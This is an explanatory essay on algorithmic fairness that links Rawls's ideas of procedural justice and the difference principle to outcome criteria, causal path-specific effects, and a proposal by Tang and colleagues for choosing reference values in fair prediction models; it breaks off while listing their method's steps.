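# Fair procedures and fair outcomes in algorithmic decisions, and Rawls's maximin idea as a guide to reference values

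## Fair procedures, fair outcomes and Rawls's principles

Algorithmic fairness is the study of what makes a decision fair when a statistical model makes it or helps to make it. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, courts to set bail, employment offices to identify the jobseekers who need the most help, and hospitals to estimate how well a kidney works. The models learn from records of a world in which sex, race and marital status affect what people earn and how others treat them. Researchers judge the resulting decisions in two ways. Outcome fairness concerns who receives which decisions or errors, whatever process produced them. Procedural fairness concerns which facts go into a decision, how the model uses them, and whether the same rules apply to everyone.

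Some systems try to repair an unfair process by replacing each person's actual sex, race or marital status at one step with a single fixed value for everybody. This raises the questions of whether the rest of the process stayed the same and whom the chosen value helps. Both questions go back to the political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), whose theory of justice is largely about how fair rules and fair results are related.

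### Two complaints about one loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model scores her on income, repayment record and marital status, and deducts points because she is unmarried. Her income is high enough that she gets the loan anyway, and she repays it. She has no complaint about the result, but she does have one about how the bank decided, because it deducted points that a married applicant would have kept.

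A different bank considers only income and repayment record, has the correct figures and applies the same cutoff to everyone. It refuses her because her income falls just short, although she would have repaid. The result is wrong, but it is hard to identify an unfair step. Similarly, where women earn less than men, the same income rule turns away more women, and critics can object to that pattern without finding fault with the rule.

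Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, makes both halves of this point about societies. He argues that people who are barred from some offices are right to feel unjustly treated, even when they benefit from the work of those who hold the offices. A good result therefore does not cancel a complaint about procedure. Consistency does not answer the complaint either, because officials could run a caste society evenly, treating like cases alike under its own rules, and the society would still be unjust. Rawls calls this consistency formal justice. It has value because people can at least foresee what the rules will do to them, but a bank that deducts the same number of points from every unmarried applicant also meets this standard.

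### Cake, trial and gambling

How much a fair procedure can guarantee depends on whether people can recognize the right result without it. Rawls separates three situations.

Several people want to divide a cake, and they agree that equal shares are fair. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece after the others have chosen. If the cutter can cut accurately and wants as much cake as possible, he does best by cutting equal pieces. This is an example of perfect procedural justice, in which there is a standard for a fair result that is independent of the procedure, and a procedure that is sure to meet it. Rawls thinks such cases are rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

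A criminal trial also has an independent standard, which is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offense. But no rules of evidence achieve this every time, and an innocent person may go to prison even though everyone followed the law carefully. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice, and he attributes the miscarriage to an unlucky combination of circumstances rather than human fault.

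Gambling has no independent standard for who ought to end up with what. If each bet has an expected gain of zero, the players join in freely and nobody cheats, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. This is pure procedural justice. It requires that the players actually play, because any division of the same stock of money could have come out of fair bets. If that possibility were enough to make a division fair, a thief could justify keeping stolen money by saying he could have won it.

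A bank that wants to lend to exactly the people who will repay is in the same position as the court. Repayment is an independent standard for its decisions, but no scoring model meets that standard every time. Much of the research on outcome fairness treats decisions this way and counts mistakes. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, instead use pure procedural justice as their model. Applying that idea to algorithmic decisions is open to dispute because Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions.

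Rawls wanted to apply the gambling model to the distribution of income and wealth. If the institutions are just and people follow the rules, the resulting holdings are just, and nobody has to keep track of who has gained relative to whom. But the institutions need continual upkeep. In a later restatement of the theory (2001), he compared the necessary rules to the player draft in professional basketball, where the champions choose last so that the teams stay evenly matched from year to year. He still needed principles for judging whether the institutions are fair.

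### Equal opportunity and the difference principle

Rawls proposes two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including the right to vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and protection from arbitrary arrest. The second governs social and economic inequalities and has two parts.

One part is fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of success, whatever social class they come from. Open competition alone does not guarantee this, because an employer can always hire the best-qualified candidate in a country where only rich families can pay for the qualification. To meet Rawls's standard, such a country would need schools that even out class barriers and laws that prevent excessive accumulations of wealth.

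The other part is the difference principle, which requires inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged." In Rawls's example, people who start out in the entrepreneurial class have better prospects than people who start out as unskilled laborers. That gap is acceptable only if narrowing it would leave the laborers even worse off, perhaps because the hope of reward leads entrepreneurs to innovate. Rawls takes no position on whether it does, which is an empirical question. He measures prospects by primary goods, which are things a person wants whatever else that person wants, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. He compares representative holders of social positions rather than named individuals.

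Rawls's principles have a strict order of priority: equal liberties, then fair opportunity, then the difference principle. A society may not take away poor people's votes in exchange for higher wages. It also may not close careers to a group just because doing so would make everyone richer, including that group. Unequal opportunity is allowed only if it increases the opportunities of those who have fewer. Rawls later admitted that he did not know whether fair opportunity should have such strict priority over the difference principle. Tang and colleagues use both parts of the second principle, fair opportunity and the difference principle, as requirements on the process behind a prediction.

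A small example shows how the difference principle chooses. Three possible institutions give two people the following amounts of income.

| Institution | Worse-off person | Better-off person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Moderate inequality | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Large inequality | 11 | 50 | 61 |

Someone who cares only about the total would choose (11, 50), and someone who objects to any gap would choose (10, 10). Someone who follows the difference principle would choose (12, 30), because the worse-off person gets 12, which is more than in either of the other two.

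Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, notes Rawls's remark that the difference principle implicitly refers to equal division as a benchmark. Both unequal institutions improve on (10, 10) for both people, so the benchmark alone cannot decide between them. Moving from (12, 30) to (11, 50) gives the better-off person 20 more but takes 1 from the person who already has less. In Rawls's terms the 50 is excessive, because lowering it to 30 would raise the other person's share, and a scheme with excessive expectations at the top is unjust. He is less critical of a scheme that falls short of the best because further gains for the better-off would still help the worse-off.

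Suppose the third institution gave (11.99, 1,000,000). Rawls himself raises the objection that it seems extraordinary for a billion dollars for the better placed to depend on a penny for the worst off. He replies that real societies do not face such choices, because where liberties are equal and opportunity is fair, competition and the spread of education keep the gaps from growing that large. This reply rests on facts about whole economies, and it offers little to someone choosing from a short list in which two options do differ in this way. For exact ties, Rawls has a supplementary rule, though he doubted it would ever be needed. Under this rule, (12, 40) is better than (12, 30) because the worse-off person gets the same and the other person gains.

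### Maximin as a rule of choice

Economists often call the choice of (12, 30) "maximin," because 12 is the largest of the minimums 10, 12 and 11. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls instead reserves the name for a rule about how one person should choose when the consequences are uncertain. The rule is to take the option whose worst possible result is best.

Rawls's illustration has three decisions and three possible circumstances, with gains in hundreds of dollars. Depending on the circumstances, the first decision yields −7, 8 or 12, the second −8, 7 or 14, and the third 5, 6 or 8. Under maximin, one chooses the third, because its worst result, a gain of 5, is better than the worst result of either other decision. The rule does not use probabilities. Someone nearly certain that the third circumstance would hold should take the second decision, which would then yield 14, and Rawls agrees that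 maximin is in general a poor guide. He thinks it makes sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could get hardly acceptable results from the alternatives.

He argues that this is roughly the situation in the original position, his thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their place in it. He uses maximin there to argue against the principle of utility, which favors the greatest total or average welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* points out, maximin and the difference principle both maximize the minimum, so it is natural to assume that one leads directly to the other.

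The two apply to different questions, however. A person who might turn out to be either of the two people in the table, and who fears the worst, would choose (12, 30) out of prudence. The difference principle favors (12, 30) even when everyone knows who will get the 12. It concerns what the better-off person can justify to the worse-off one and does not depend on anyone's fear. Rawls worried that a shared name would suggest that his whole case depended on an extreme aversion to risk. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had still used the economists' name for the principle of distribution, but he warned that it and the choice rule were "two very different things" and gave reasons for the principle that were meant to be independent of the rule.

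### Three tests of outcomes

Research on algorithms has instead mostly compared results across groups. It mainly uses three criteria, based on quantities that anyone can compute from a table of predictions and later events.

- Equal selection rates. The model approves, or flags, the same share of each group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* likens this to the American legal concept of disparate impact.
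- Equal error rates. People who turn out alike face the same chance of a mistake, whichever group they belong to. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives whom the model flags; the false negative rate is the share of actual positives whom it misses. When both match across groups, researchers speak of equalized odds.
- Equal meaning of scores. Among people with the same score, the same share turns out positive in each group. For a yes-or-no label the usual term is predictive parity. Calibration is the related demand on every value of a numerical score.

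The last two are incompatible in most real cases, although they sound compatible. Suppose a lender flags the applicants it expects to default. Each of two groups has 100 applicants. In group A 50 would default, and in group B 20 would, so the groups' base rates (the shares who would default) are 50 and 20 percent. In both groups, the lender's model flags 80 percent of the people who would default, and 80 percent of the people it flags would default. The second figure is called precision, or positive predictive value.

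| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged, would default | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Detection | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but among applicants who would have repaid, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

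The conflict depends on how the false positive rate is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it differently, as the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. That would give 20 percent in each group (10 out of 50 and 4 out of 20), and the conflict would disappear. But this figure is just 100 percent minus the precision of 80 percent. The dispute is about how often the model wrongly flags people who would have repaid.

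No cleverer model could escape the problem, because the quantities hang together arithmetically. Write p for a group's base rate, v for precision and d for detection. The people correctly flagged make up a share p × d of the group. For each of them there are (1 − v)/v people wrongly flagged. Dividing by the share of actual negatives, 1 − p, gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × d.

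For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Because v and d are the same for both groups, the difference in p makes their false positive rates differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates this result, which goes back to Chouldechova, with its two exceptions: the groups have equal base rates, or the model never errs. Neither exception is common. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes that in criminal justice, the base rates of men and women differ far more than those of any racial groups.

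The lender can equalize the false positive rates if it gives up either equal detection rates or equal precision. It could keep precision at 80 percent and cut group A's false positive rate to 5 percent, but it would then detect only 10 of the 50 future defaulters in group A, against 16 of 20 in group B. Or it could keep detection at 80 percent and let group B's false positive rate rise to 20 percent. It would then flag 16 people in group B who would have repaid along with 16 who would not, so only half of the flags in that group would be correct. Equalizing selection rates would require a different change. The model in the table flags 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. If the lender flagged 35 in each, at least 15 of those flagged in group B would have repaid.

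This conflict became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does not base its scores on race. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool had wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and had more often mislabeled white defendants as low risk. The maker, then called Northpointe and now Equivant, replied that calibration was the better criterion and that COMPAS met it, as *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recounts. Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) found that the scores were approximately calibrated, that they satisfied predictive parity when the cutoff for "high risk" was 4 or above on the ten-point scale, and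 that both kinds of error rate were unequal across the whole range of cutoffs. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) also found in the same data that Black defendants received high-risk labels more often, relative to how often they actually reoffended, than white defendants did.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a partial solution, a procedure that reworked the COMPAS scores so that the tool gave both calibrated numbers and "high" or "low" labels with equal error rates. The identity still applies to the labels, so when error rates are equal and base rates differ, a "high" label has to be right more often in one group than in the other. This is why a judge is better served by reading the numbers than by reading only the label.

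Which criterion matters may also depend on what follows from the prediction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads against a single threshold. Some philosophers have looked for a more general answer. Hedden, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires, since otherwise the same score would be different evidence about different people. Eva argues that average scores should follow the base rates, because it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The encyclopedia entry uses airport security as a counterexample. Everyone's bag is scanned, although passengers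 are not all equally likely to carry something forbidden, and most people consider this uniform treatment fair. Fairness therefore sometimes requires ignoring a real difference between people. Green and Hu go further and doubt that an incompatibility between statistics shows anything about fairness as such.

### Links, mediators and counterfactuals

None of these criteria depends on how the model arrived at its labels. Two lenders could produce the table above, one by using repayment records and the other partly by penalizing unmarried applicants. To locate unfairness in a process, researchers draw it as a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. One variable is a direct cause of another if intervening to change the first, while holding all other variables fixed, changes the distribution of the second.

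A causal diagram might have four variables: sex, marital status, experience and income. Arrows, called links, run from sex to each of the other three, and from marital status and experience to income. Marital status and experience are mediators between sex and income, because part of the influence of sex on income passes through each of them. The whole chain of causes is the data-generating process, which produces the records a model learns from.

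Suppose, using invented numbers, that predicted income in thousands of dollars is 20, plus 4 for a man, plus 6 for a married person, plus 1 for each year of experience. Suppose also that being a man raises the chance of being married by 20 percentage points and adds two years of experience on average. Sex then affects predicted income by three routes in the graph. The direct link adds 4, the route through marriage adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the route through experience adds 2 × 1 = 2. On average, men's predicted income is therefore 7.2 higher than women's.

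A path-specific effect is the part of that gap that travels by chosen routes. A critic who accepts higher pay for experience, but rejects the direct link and the route through marriage, would object to 5.2 of the 7.2. Another critic might say that women have less experience because employers passed them over, and would object to all of it. The arithmetic cannot settle that disagreement. (Multiplying along a route and adding up the routes works because the example is linear; more complicated models need more elaborate calculations.)

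A counterfactual concerns one person. Suppose an unmarried woman with eight years of experience earns 30. The formula predicts 28, and the remaining 2 stands for everything about her that the graph leaves out. To calculate what she would have earned as a man, we keep the 2, change her sex and work out how that affects her earnings. If the model implies that as a man she would have been married and had ten years of experience, she would have earned 20 + 4 + 6 + 10 + 2 = 42. If we count only the direct effect of sex and leave her marital status and experience unchanged, she would have earned 20 + 4 + 0 + 8 + 2 = 34.

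Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. It requires that a decision about a person be the same as it would have been had that person's sex, race or other protected feature been different. Path-specific versions apply the change only along causal paths judged unfair, so a difference in experience may still affect the decision. Both depend on a correct causal graph. Tang and colleagues also object that these criteria start from a model of the process but end by measuring an effect on the outcome, without assessing the properties of the process itself. Their alternative uses three notions.

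An objectionable component is a causal link that someone has judged to carry unfair influence, such as the direct link from sex to income. The link doesn't have to start from a legally protected feature, since people also face discrimination over their height, accent or marital status.

A neutral component is a causal link that nobody has judged unfair, such as the link from experience to income for the first critic above. Calling a link neutral does not mean that it is fair.

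A reference value is a fixed value that a system uses for everyone on an objectionable link, in place of each person's own value. Tang and colleagues call it a reference point. In the example, using "married" for everyone on the link from marital status to income raises the unmarried woman's predicted income by 6. Using "unmarried" instead leaves hers unchanged and lowers every married person's by 6. In either case, a year of experience adds 1 to predicted income.

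## A fairness constraint that changes parts of a model nobody objected to

One common way to remove unfair influence from a model is to add a condition when fitting it, for example that sex has no effect on predicted income by certain routes. The computer then looks for the most accurate coefficients that meet the condition. The condition concerns objectionable links, but the fitting adjusts all the coefficients together, so a neutral link, such as the one from experience to income, can become stronger or weaker.

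Tang and colleagues call this disguised procedural unfairness and, in slides about the work, describe it as an "unintentional side-effect on neutral components." A researcher who checks only the effect named in the condition will find nothing wrong. The term also covers a different failure, in which the procedure doesn't ensure that the remaining inequalities are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

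### A linear model with five variables

The demonstration uses a model from earlier research with five variables, A, C, M, L and Y. It helps to read A as sex, C as age, M as marital status, L as education and Y as income, which is close to what the letters stand for when the researchers turn to census data. A is either 0 or 1. C varies at random and does not depend on A. The other three variables follow from the ones before them:

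M = θAM·A + θCM·C + constant + noise

L = θAL·A + θCL·C + θML·M + constant + noise

Y = θAY·A + θCY·C + θMY·M + θLY·L + constant + noise

Each θ is a coefficient whose two letters name the start and end of a link. For example, θCY is the change in income for one more unit of age when sex, marital status and education stay the same.

The objection in this example is to the direct influence of sex on income and to any influence that passes from sex through marital status. That makes three routes: A→Y, A→M→Y and A→M→L→Y. The same arithmetic as in the earlier income example gives

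path-specific effect = θAY + θAM × (θMY + θML × θLY).

This sum excludes the route A→L→Y, so a difference in income counts as acceptable if it results from men and women having different educations for reasons unrelated to marriage. The link C→Y is neutral under any interpretation because it is on none of the three objectionable routes. L→Y is harder to classify because it is on one objectionable route and two acceptable ones, A→L→Y and C→L→Y.

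Tang and colleagues test two earlier ways of removing this effect. Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) treat marital status as a proxy, meaning a variable that unjustifiably passes on the influence of sex. Their approach requires θAY = 0 and θMY + θML × θLY = 0, so marital status has no net effect on income for anyone. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) instead keep the path-specific effect as a whole within a small bound. Setting θAY = 0 and θAM = 0 is enough. Marital status can still affect predicted income, but sex no longer affects predicted marital status.

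Because the data are simulated, the researchers know the true coefficients. They measure the difference between each fitted coefficient and the true one as a fraction of the true one's size, so an unaltered link has a value of about zero. Several neutral links had values well away from zero. The coefficient of C→Y moved by different amounts in different fits. The researchers present two sets of coefficients that both satisfy the Kilbertus condition, so it does not have a unique solution.

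The Kilbertus condition leaves much open. If θML is 0.5, the condition holds when θMY is −0.5 and θLY is 1, and also when θMY is −1 and θLY is 2. A unit of education is worth twice as much in the second case. In both cases the model assigns a married person a lower income than a single person with at least as much education. The deduction for marriage cancels, on average, what marriage adds through education.

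### The same effect by hand

A smaller model shows why a neutral coefficient moves. Leave out education, and suppose that

Y = 2A + C + M, where M = A + 0.5C + noise.

Suppose also that half the people at every age have A = 1, and that the noise is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The table gives the average income of people with C = 0 and C = 2.

| | C = 0 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0 | 3 |
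| A = 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Everyone | 1.5 | 4.5 |

An ordinary fit to enough data recovers the true coefficients, which are 2 for A, 1 for C and 1 for M. With no education variable, the Kilbertus condition forces the coefficients of A and M to zero, so only C is left to explain income. Average income rises by 3 when C rises by 2, so the refitted coefficient of C is 1.5. The extra 0.5 is age's effect on income through marital status, which the coefficient of C now includes because the coefficient of M is zero.

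If we instead keep the ordinary fit and delete the terms 2A and M, we get Y = C, and the coefficient of C is still 1.

Nabi and Shpitser's condition moves the same coefficient in the opposite direction. It forces out A but lets the model use M to predict income. Because people with A = 1 tend to have higher M, the coefficient of M absorbs part of the missing effect of A and rises from 1 to 2. Among people with the same M, those with higher C are less likely to have A = 1, since age already accounts for more of their M. The coefficient of C therefore drops to 0.5. (The exact figures depend on how much noise there is in M.)

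| Treatment | A | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Force A and M to zero, then refit | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Force A to zero, then refit | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ordinary fit, then delete A and M | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Raising the coefficient on C from 1 to 1.5 doesn't affect who gets a loan if the lender ranks applicants by C alone, because their order stays the same. It can if the model includes other variables. Suppose the model also has a test score, unrelated to the other variables, that adds 1 per point. One applicant has C = 2 and a test score of 0, and another has C = 0 and a test score of 2.5. With a coefficient of 1 on C, the second applicant is ahead by 2.5 to 2. With a coefficient of 1.5, the first is ahead by 3 to 2.5. The repair reversed their order even though nobody had complained about how the lender weighed age against test scores.

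### Two arguments against altering neutral links

Tang and colleagues conclude that a repair must not arbitrarily alter neutral components. They derive this from Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, which they read as ruling out the influence of arbitrary contingencies, although Rawls meant contingencies such as the class a person is born into. They also give two arguments that do not depend on Rawls.

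An altered link may no longer be neutral. Suppose a review panel examines the link from age to income, with each unit of age counting for 1, and finds nothing wrong with it. If the lender then uses 1.5, it is relying on the panel's approval of a different link.

How much this proves depends on what the panel approved. If it decided only that age may count, then 1.5 is as acceptable as 1. If it decided that age may count for as much as it really does, then any other figure needs a new decision. Even on the stricter reading, the argument shows only that someone should review the link again, and the review may find that 1.5 is fine. Coefficients also move for ordinary reasons, such as a small sample, and people do not usually call that unfair. But sampling error shrinks as the data grow, while this coefficient would still be 1.5 with unlimited data.

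The other argument is that nothing justifies one alteration over another. Tang and colleagues compare fits that all aim to remove the same influence of sex but assign different coefficients to C→Y, and they see no obvious reason to prefer any of them.

In the small model, 1.5 can be justified as the total effect of age on income, 1 directly plus 0.5 through marital status. If a person's age went up by one unit and marital status responded as it normally does, income would go up by 1.5 on average. A defender of the refit can say that the coefficient changed because it now measures a different quantity, one with a clear meaning.

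Whether it is the right quantity depends on the original objection. Some critics object only to the influence sex has through marital status. They don't object to older people earning more partly because more of them are married, so they should want age to count for 1.5 in total. For them, deleting the whole M term is a mistake because it removes 0.5 of acceptable influence. Other critics think a lender should not consider marital status at all. For them, the refit fails because it brings back the advantage of being married through the age coefficient.

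Deletion can satisfy either critic if the critic says which link is at fault. To satisfy the critic who objects to marital status as such, the lender deletes M→Y, and age then counts for 1. To satisfy the other critic, the lender deletes A→Y and A→M but keeps M→Y. Age then counts for 1 directly and another 0.5 through the repaired value of M. The coefficient of C→Y is still 1 in both cases. This favors describing objections link by link, as Tang and colleagues do, because the lender can't tell from a complaint about a whole route which link to change.

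More recent work on linear models has tried to make such alterations less arbitrary. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models* (2025) derives a formula for the optimal fair linear model and gives guidance on adjusting the coefficients. It also distinguishes unfairness that comes directly from the sensitive variable and unfairness that comes through other variables. Its fairness condition is demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. The conference version, *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models Under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2026), agrees with Tang and colleagues that the effects of fairness constraints on coefficients "remain opaque."

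With an explicit formula, a lender can at least explain why a coefficient changed by a certain amount, by showing that the new model is the most accurate one that meets the condition. If the condition itself is justified, this answers the complaint that nobody can justify the size of the change. It doesn't answer someone who thinks the neutral link should have stayed as it was, because the applicant may not share the lender's aim of maximizing accuracy under the condition. It also doesn't help the lender choose between the two Kilbertus fits, whose coefficients differed under the same condition. That choice would need a further rule, such as taking the fit closest to the unconstrained one.

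### Whether the coefficients are the process

So far, "process" has meant both how the world produces incomes, through employers, schools and marriages, and how a lender turns an applicant's records into a score. Refitting the lender's model changes only the second, so changing a coefficient from 1 to 1.5 does not raise older workers' pay.

Tang and colleagues connect the two by having the predictor follow the causal graph. They fit a small model for each variable and its direct causes, then chain these models together to get a prediction. If the fits are accurate, the coefficients both describe the world and serve as the rules of the decision. Constraining a model sacrifices part of the description to change the decision. Someone who builds a constrained model can fairly say that 1.5 was never meant to estimate the direct effect of age.

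*Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, a thesis from the London School of Economics, argues that discussions of algorithmic fairness have conflated two separate problems, fairness in predictions and fairness in allocation. Under that distinction, an altered coefficient first affects the prediction. Whether it makes the allocation unfair depends on how the lender uses the prediction, including where it sets the cutoff.

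The small model contains a harder case for anyone who judges a process by its coefficients. When Tang and colleagues put Nabi and Shpitser's approach into use, they do not enter each person's own M and L. They draw many values from the fitted model and average the results. In the small model, M averages 0.5 + 0.5C. The fitted formula for income, including its constant, is 0.5 + 0.5C + 2M. Putting the average of M into it gives

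0.5 + 0.5C + 2 × (0.5 + 0.5C) = 1.5 + 1.5C.

This is the same prediction as in the Kilbertus refit, where people with C = 0 get 1.5 and each unit of C adds 1.5. Every applicant gets the same score from both models, and age has the same total effect in both. Yet the coefficient of C→Y is 0.5 in one and 1.5 in the other, so comparing coefficients would suggest that the weight of age was halved in one model and raised by half in the other.

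The agreement depends on averaging out M. If the second lender entered each applicant's own M, it would give that variable a weight of 2, and the two lenders would treat many people differently. A better way to test whether a repair left the neutral parts alone is therefore to check how predictions respond to neutral facts when the system is in use. Tang and colleagues suggest something similar to improve the older methods, which is to measure the effects along all the neutral routes as well and require them to stay near their values in an unconstrained fit. They note that this may be difficult in practice, because it requires listing every route and checking whether the data can identify the effect along each one.

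### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

Suppose that a lender uses one of the two Kilbertus fits and has no reason for choosing it over the other. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that, in general, this does not wrong the applicants who would have done better under the other fit.

They start by distinguishing several meanings of "arbitrary". It can mean unpredictable, but people are entitled to a predictable decision only in special circumstances, such as when they relied on criteria an employer advertised. It can mean unconstrained by rules, but an algorithm is a set of rules and gives the same result for the same inputs. They think the usual complaint is best understood as saying that the decision does not serve the decision-maker's own aims. A lender that wants to make money would be acting arbitrarily in this sense if its model were bad at finding profitable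 borrowers.

A single mistake is not enough to show this, because every model makes some. A rejected applicant who would have repaid has to show that another method would have served the lender better over all its cases. Creel and Hellman hold that even an arbitrary decision is not a moral problem when it is isolated, unless it violates some other right. Their example is a hiring manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces. The criterion is silly, but the manager has no general duty to the candidates to use a sensible one.

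By this standard, a change in the coefficient of C→Y does not wrong anyone merely by being arbitrary. If the two fits are equally accurate, choosing either one is not even arbitrary in the sense that Creel and Hellman think matters most. Tang and colleagues therefore need another basis for their prohibition, so their case depends heavily on the appeal to fair equality of opportunity. Creel and Hellman, however, restrict their discussion to areas where nothing prescribes the criteria for a decision, and they concentrate on private lenders and employers. A court or a benefits office may owe people reasons that a private lender does not.

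Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many institutions use the same system. One model then replaces thousands of people who each had their own odd criteria, so an applicant it misjudges may be rejected everywhere. When they wrote, more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated product to screen job candidates. Creel and Hellman think that such exclusion needs a justification, and that there is none if the criterion is arbitrary. The harm can occur even if the system passes the standard statistical tests of fairness.

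This applies to fairness constraints, because lenders may well get them from the same software. If every lender's model shifts the weight of age in the same way, an applicant who loses from the shift cannot avoid it by going to another bank. Creel and Hellman propose breaking up the uniformity, for example by building some randomness into the algorithm. By that reasoning, it would be better for lenders to have different fits than to share one. Tang and colleagues, however, see the lack of a unique fit as a defect in the procedure.

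### Why deleting terms is not a general solution

Deletion after an unconstrained fit seems to avoid most of these problems. Tang and colleagues consider it as a first attempt and accept that it does not arbitrarily alter neutral links. It works if the causal graph is correct, the type of model is flexible enough and there are enough data for the estimates to come close to the true coefficients. But they reject it as a general strategy, mainly because it needs a model in which each link has its own term.

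An additive model adds up the contributions of the links. Each contribution may be nonlinear, and the model may transform the total afterward, for example into a probability. Deleting the objectionable links still makes sense, because their terms are separate from the rest.

Suppose that each unit of experience adds 1 to a woman's income and 2 to a man's. With A = 1 for men, the formula is Y = C + A·C, where C now stands for experience. Deleting the term that contains sex leaves Y = C, so a unit of experience adds 1 to everyone's income. Someone else might code sex the other way, with B = 1 for women. The formula is then Y = 2C − B·C, which makes the same predictions for everybody. Deleting the term that contains sex now leaves Y = 2C, so a unit of experience adds 2. The neutral effect of experience is therefore either 1 or 2, depending on which sex is coded as zero.

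Recoding does much less damage in the additive model. Y = 2A + C + M becomes Y = 2 − 2B + C + M, and C has a coefficient of 1 in both versions after the sex term is deleted. The predictions still differ by 2 for everyone, which matters if the lender uses a fixed cutoff. Deleting a term is the same as entering zero for every applicant, so it always involves choosing a value, even if nobody does so deliberately. Under Tang and colleagues' rule, the value is chosen openly, with the least advantaged in mind.

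Neural networks are even further from an additive structure. A network mixes its inputs in an intermediate layer, transforms the mixtures and then combines them again, so a weight in a later layer may apply to sex and experience at once. Tang and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to sort all the weights into those that belong to objectionable links and those that belong to neutral ones.

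Deletion can cause problems in a linear model too, when the fairness condition involves products of coefficients. Setting θMY and θLY to zero satisfies the second half of the Kilbertus condition, but it also removes the influence of education on income, including education that has nothing to do with sex or marriage. Setting θMY and θML to zero also satisfies the condition but keeps that influence. Other solutions may predict better than either, so the lender again has to explain its choice.

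### The applicants whom every model rejected

Tang and colleagues use the five-variable model again to illustrate the other half of disguised procedural unfairness, the failure to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. They compare four models: an ordinary regression, the two Kilbertus fits and the Nabi and Shpitser fit. Under each model, applicants get approved if their predicted value is above a threshold, and a high threshold represents scarce resources. Tang and colleagues then look for applicants who get the same decision under all four models.

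The disadvantaged group makes up 40.0 percent of the simulated population. It makes up 43.9 percent of the people every model rejects at a threshold of 0.6, and 33.3 percent of the people every model accepts at a threshold of 0.3.

The two groups' chances differ by more than these shares show. The people every model rejects at 0.6 make up about 73 percent of the disadvantaged group (29.3 percent of the whole population) and about 63 percent of everyone else (37.5 percent of the whole population). The people every model accepts at 0.3 make up about 68 percent of the disadvantaged group and about 91 percent of everyone else.

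Tang and colleagues take this as a violation of the difference principle. According to the figures, disadvantaged people fare worse on the decisions where all the models agree, but a gap alone doesn't violate the principle. In the earlier income example, the principle favored (12, 30) because both alternatives gave the worse-off person less.

The same holds for approvals. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, 40 of them disadvantaged, and can approve 50. Its present policy approves 15 disadvantaged people and 35 others. If the only other workable policy would approve 12 and 38, the lender is already doing the best it can for the disadvantaged group. If another workable policy would approve 18 and 32, the lender is in breach. The disparity in its present decisions is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether the lender is in breach.

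Some disparity may also come from links that nobody in the example objects to. In the model, sex can affect education directly and education can affect income, and none of the fairness conditions was meant to remove that route. Anyone who thinks the route is unfair would need to add it to the objectionable components. If it is accepted as fair, the groups' approval rates can be expected to differ even after a perfect repair.

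The figures also do not show whether the fairness constraints helped. The ordinary regression is one of the four models, so the group rejected by all four excludes anyone whom the regression rejects but the other three accept. A comparison between policies would need to count such changes. To establish a breach, the researchers would have to hold the number of approvals fixed and find a feasible policy that approves more of the disadvantaged group than the current policy does.

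## A rule for choosing reference values that benefit the least advantaged

Tang and colleagues keep the fitted coefficients but replace the input to every objectionable link with a reference value when the model scores an applicant. They search for the reference values that give the least advantaged people the highest predictions. The method also works for neural networks, because anyone can see where sex enters the network.

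### Working from causes to effects

A variable together with its direct causes forms a local causal module. The earlier income example has three modules: one predicts marital status from sex, one predicts experience from sex, and one predicts income from sex, marital status and experience. Tang and colleagues fit each module separately, using a small neural network and no fairness condition. They then put the variables in an order where every cause comes before its effects, and go through the modules in that order. Each input gets its value from the first of these instructions that applies:

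1. If the link from the input is objectionable, use the reference value for that link.
2. If the link is neutral but a reference value has entered on some link that leads to the input, use the recomputed value of the input.
3. Otherwise, use the value in the person's record.

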